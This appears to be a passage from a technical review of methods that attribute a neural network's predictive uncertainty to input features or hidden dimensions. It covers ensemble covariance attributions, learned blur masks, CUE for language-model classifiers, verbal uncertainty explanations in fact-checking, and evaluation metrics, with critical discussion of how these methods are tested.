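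Bley and colleagues summarise the matrix either by keeping only the diagonal or by adding to each diagonal entry the covariances in its row. Adding the covariances preserves the total variance and gives both features zero in the second ensemble. Surprisingly, the diagonal alone did better in their tests. They removed features from most to least important and measured the area under the curve of remaining uncertainty, where lower is better. Across seven regression datasets with ensembles of ten networks, the average area was 0.269 for the diagonal, 0.284 with the covariances added, and 0.288 for the same attribution method (layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP) applied directly to the variance. They suggest that interactions between features hold only near the original input and become unreliable as more features are removed.

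Bley and colleagues say that their framework places no specific restriction on the attribution method. But Schiller and colleagues require the method to be conservative, meaning that the scores add up to the output, and linear, meaning that the attribution of a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Linearity justifies building an attribution of the variance from attributions of the predictions.

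LIME and sampled Shapley values add their own randomness. If we explained ten identical networks with LIME using different random samples, the diagonal of the covariance matrix would be positive even though the networks' predictions would be the same. Integrated gradients scores add up to the output minus the baseline's output, so their covariances add up to the predictive variance if every member gives the same output for the baseline, but not in general.

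One experiment tested whether the method could find a known gap in the training data. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, leaving out every photograph with eyeglasses, and then fine-tuned them on the missing photographs. The method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses before fine-tuning and much less afterwards. A second experiment with hats gave a similar result. Bley and colleagues had selected the 100 photographs whose uncertainty fell most, so the fall is unsurprising, but the selection didn't determine which part of the image the method would attribute the fall to.

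### Learned masks and latent codes

Wang, Biswas and Ji (2024), in *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations*, search for a small region whose alteration lowers an image classifier's uncertainty. If $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, $\hat x$ is a blurred copy of the image and $U$ is the uncertainty, they minimise

$$U\big((1-M)\odot x + M\odot \hat x\big) + \lambda\,\|M\|$$

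The mask combines segments found by an existing image-segmentation model, so it tends to cover recognisable objects or parts. The search adjusts the probability of including each segment and the strength of the blur. The blur is adjustable because ordinary masking raises uncertainty even when it covers the region that made the model uncertain.

The resulting mask shows where blurring reduces uncertainty, so it misses causes that blurring doesn't fix. The search also minimises the quantity that a removal test measures. A good score on a removal test that uses similar blurring would therefore be weaker evidence for this method than for one that doesn't optimise that quantity.

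For text, *CUE* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) perturbs the hidden state of a classifier built on a pretrained language model such as BERT. Unlike CLUE, it looks for a change that raises entropy. Li and colleagues freeze the classifier and insert a variational autoencoder just before its last layer. They train the autoencoder to reconstruct the hidden state closely and preserve the prediction as far as possible, while increasing the predictive entropy. They use the difference between the original and reconstructed states to identify the dimensions of the autoencoder's code that matter most. They then trace these dimensions back to words by comparing them with the hidden states of individual tokens, assuming that adjacent layers have similar representations.

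They justify raising entropy by splitting the expected squared error into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. If the error is fixed, more aleatoric uncertainty must mean less epistemic uncertainty. However, they use the entropy of the altered prediction as a stand-in for the randomness of the true labels, and flattening a prediction changes neither the labels nor what the classifier has learned.

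CUE improved calibration in most cases. For RoBERTa on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the expected calibration error fell from 11.0% to 4.7%, while the average entropy rose from 0.33 to 0.61 nats and accuracy barely changed. However, flattening an overconfident classifier's predictions can improve its calibration even if the source of its uncertainty has not been located. Editing the text is a more relevant test. CUE had identified the phrase "itchy trigger fingers" as a source of uncertainty in a comment about being banned from a forum. Replacing the phrase with more common words made the classifier more confident, as we would expect if CUE was right, but this is a single case.

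### Why removal is a poor test of uncertainty

Bley and colleagues tested attributions with feature flipping, which applies the deletion curve to uncertainty. If the attribution is right, uncertainty should fall quickly as features are removed. But removing features can produce unfamiliar inputs, which can make a bad attribution look good in tests of predictions. In tests of uncertainty, they can also make a correct attribution fail, because an unfamiliar input can raise uncertainty even when a source of it has been removed.

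In the first ensemble above, the whole variance of 1 came from the ears. Suppose we cover them with a grey patch that neither network has seen before, and the patch contributes +2 (evidence for "dog") to the first network's output and −2 (evidence for "cat") to the second's. The outputs become 5 and 1, so the variance rises from 1 to 4 even though we removed the only feature that had made them differ.

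Researchers have tried to limit this problem. Bley and colleagues replace removed features with values that are likely given the remaining ones. Perez and colleagues blur pixels and record the largest reduction in entropy reached so far, which ignores any later rise. They need a rule like this because they choose the blur strength to make the model as uncertain as possible about fully blurred images. But this score can never fall below zero, and even a poor ranking gets credit for a temporary reduction in entropy.

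The problem persists in Schiller and colleagues' results. They predicted wine quality with a network that used Monte Carlo dropout, and the feature-flipping score was above 1 for all five attribution methods. This suggests that uncertainty was higher on average during the removals than before them. They warn that removing features can create new uncertainty, and that small changes look large when the original uncertainty is low.

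### Explanations in words

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that adds words rather than removing parts of the input. It is unrelated to the counterfactual method of the same name by Antorán and colleagues. A language model predicts whether several pieces of evidence support or refute a claim, then generates a few sentences explaining its uncertainty. To guide the explanation, the method finds pairs of phrases linked by attention, and a second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

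Their test of faithfulness, *Entropy-CCT*, inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input. It records the absolute change in predictive entropy, $\Delta u$, and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. If the explanations are faithful, they should mention the words that changed the entropy most. The score is a correlation:

$$r = \frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\Delta u}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta u)}\,\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

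where $\pi$ is the share of explanations that mention the word.

When Sun and colleagues only asked the models to explain their uncertainty, all six correlations were negative, from −0.028 to −0.130. Supplying the phrase pairs and steering the model's attention towards them raised the correlations to between 0.020 and 0.102, but even the highest is low. If the explanations mentioned the inserted word half the time, a correlation of 0.102 would mean that mentioned words changed the entropy by only about a fifth of a standard deviation more than unmentioned words.

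The low scores may be partly due to the method selecting phrases with the attention head that matters most for the model's *answer*. The phrases that support an answer are not necessarily the ones that cause uncertainty. Entropy-CCT also ignores whether a word increased or decreased the uncertainty, so an explanation that gets this backwards could still receive full credit.

Twelve people compared the explanations and ranked those from CLUE first about twice as often as those from the simple prompt. They slightly preferred the version without attention steering, even though that version scored lower on faithfulness, so the more plausible explanations were again the less faithful ones.

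### Eight metrics and little agreement

Schiller and colleagues propose a wider set of tests: eight metrics for five properties. Besides feature flipping, they measure whether an attribution stays the same when recomputed with new random seeds, whether it stays similar for similar inputs, and how many features it spreads its scores over. They also introduce *conveyance*, or how reliably uncertainty in a model reaches the attribution.

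Conveyance has two kinds of metric. *Relative rank improvement* moves one feature to four standard deviations above its mean and checks whether its rank in the uncertainty attribution rises. *Uncertainty conveyance similarity* compares the attribution with a prediction from the network's slopes. If dropout removes each activation $a_j$ with probability $p$, and $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which the attribution score of feature $i$ changes with $a_j$, the predicted variance of that score is

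$$p(1-p)\sum_j J_{ij}^2\,a_j^2$$

The table shows some of the results for wine quality with dropout. "Seeds" is the rank correlation between repeated attributions of the same input.

| Attribution method | Seeds (high is good) | Rank improvement (high is good) | Similarity to prediction, by rank (high is good) | Feature flipping (low is good) | Change for similar inputs (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
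| LRP | 0.961 | 0.715 | 0.875 | 1.115 | 24.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.719 | 0.899 | 1.119 | 25.9 |
| Input times gradient | 0.966 | 0.719 | 0.689 | 1.124 | 26.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.005 | −0.498 | 0.041 | 1.219 | 4.5 |
| LIME | 0.128 | −2.012 | 0.156 | 1.209 | 510.4 |

The first three methods, which pass gradients or relevance scores back through the network, were much better on consistency and conveyance. Schiller and colleagues expected this because all the attributions use the diagonal of the covariance matrix, and LIME and sampled Shapley values don't meet the conditions for using it. They included these two methods to see whether the metrics would detect the problem. The results are better evidence about which metrics work than about whether perturbation methods in general can explain uncertainty. The metric in the last column failed this test because it favoured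 sampled Shapley values, whose rankings were essentially unrelated from one seed to the next.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they didn't test methods based purely on perturbation because those required too much computation. Rank improvement was negative for every method they did test, meaning that when they inverted the colours of small patches, those patches usually moved down the uncertainty ranking. The attributions may have been poor, or inverting colours may be a poor way to create uncertainty in a digit.

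Agreement between methods was also low. For each metric, Schiller and colleagues measured how strongly the scores of pairs of attribution methods correlated across inputs. Most of these correlations were below 0.5. For feature flipping, the correlation was 0.821 on wine quality and 0.036 on MNIST. The two kinds of conveyance metric were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the two kinds measure different aspects of conveyance and that no single metric is sufficient. The low correlation also leaves open whether conveyance is a single property.

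### Attributing uncertainty to hidden dimensions

Uncertainty attribution can also target a model's internal components. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, study graph neural networks that predict the properties of molecules. An ordinary network turns each molecule into a hidden state $z$ with 64 dimensions, and a Bayesian output layer multiplies $z$ by uncertain weights. If weight $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the weights are independent, the variance of the prediction is approximately

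$$\sum_i z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

Each term is the contribution of one hidden dimension, so the attribution adds up to the variance.

Choi and colleagues found that the distributions of the weights widened with more training data, although one would expect them to narrow. The average $\sigma_i$ rose from 0.05 with 1% of the data to 0.11 with 20%, yet the uncertainty of the predictions fell. They attribute this to *latent-posterior alignment*, in which the network learns to put the large values of the hidden state $z$ in dimensions where the weights are well determined. For example, with $\sigma = (0.3, 0.1)$, the variance is 0.18 for a hidden state of $(1, 3)$ and 0.82 for $(3, 1)$.

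Choi and colleagues tested this explanation by training new networks with penalties designed to disrupt the alignment. One penalised alignment directly, and two others penalised large hidden states. All three weakened alignment and raised predictive uncertainty, but also lowered accuracy. The researchers take this as support for a causal contribution from alignment, but acknowledge that the penalties also changed the length and sparsity of the hidden states, the network's capacity and the course of training. They therefore don't claim to have isolated the effect of alignment or shown that it is the only cause.

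For a trained network, the formula already guarantees that moving $z$ towards well-determined dimensions, while keeping its length fixed, lowers the variance. The experiment is meant to show that alignment explains why uncertainty falls as training data accumulate, and the side effects of the penalties matter for that claim.

Choi and colleagues also trained networks with a reward for alignment. Predictive uncertainty fell, while accuracy and calibration error stayed about the same. The remaining uncertainty tracked the density of the training data more closely, which could help chemists choose molecules to study next. But since the predictions were no more accurate, the lower uncertainty isn't evidence that the network had learned more about the molecules.
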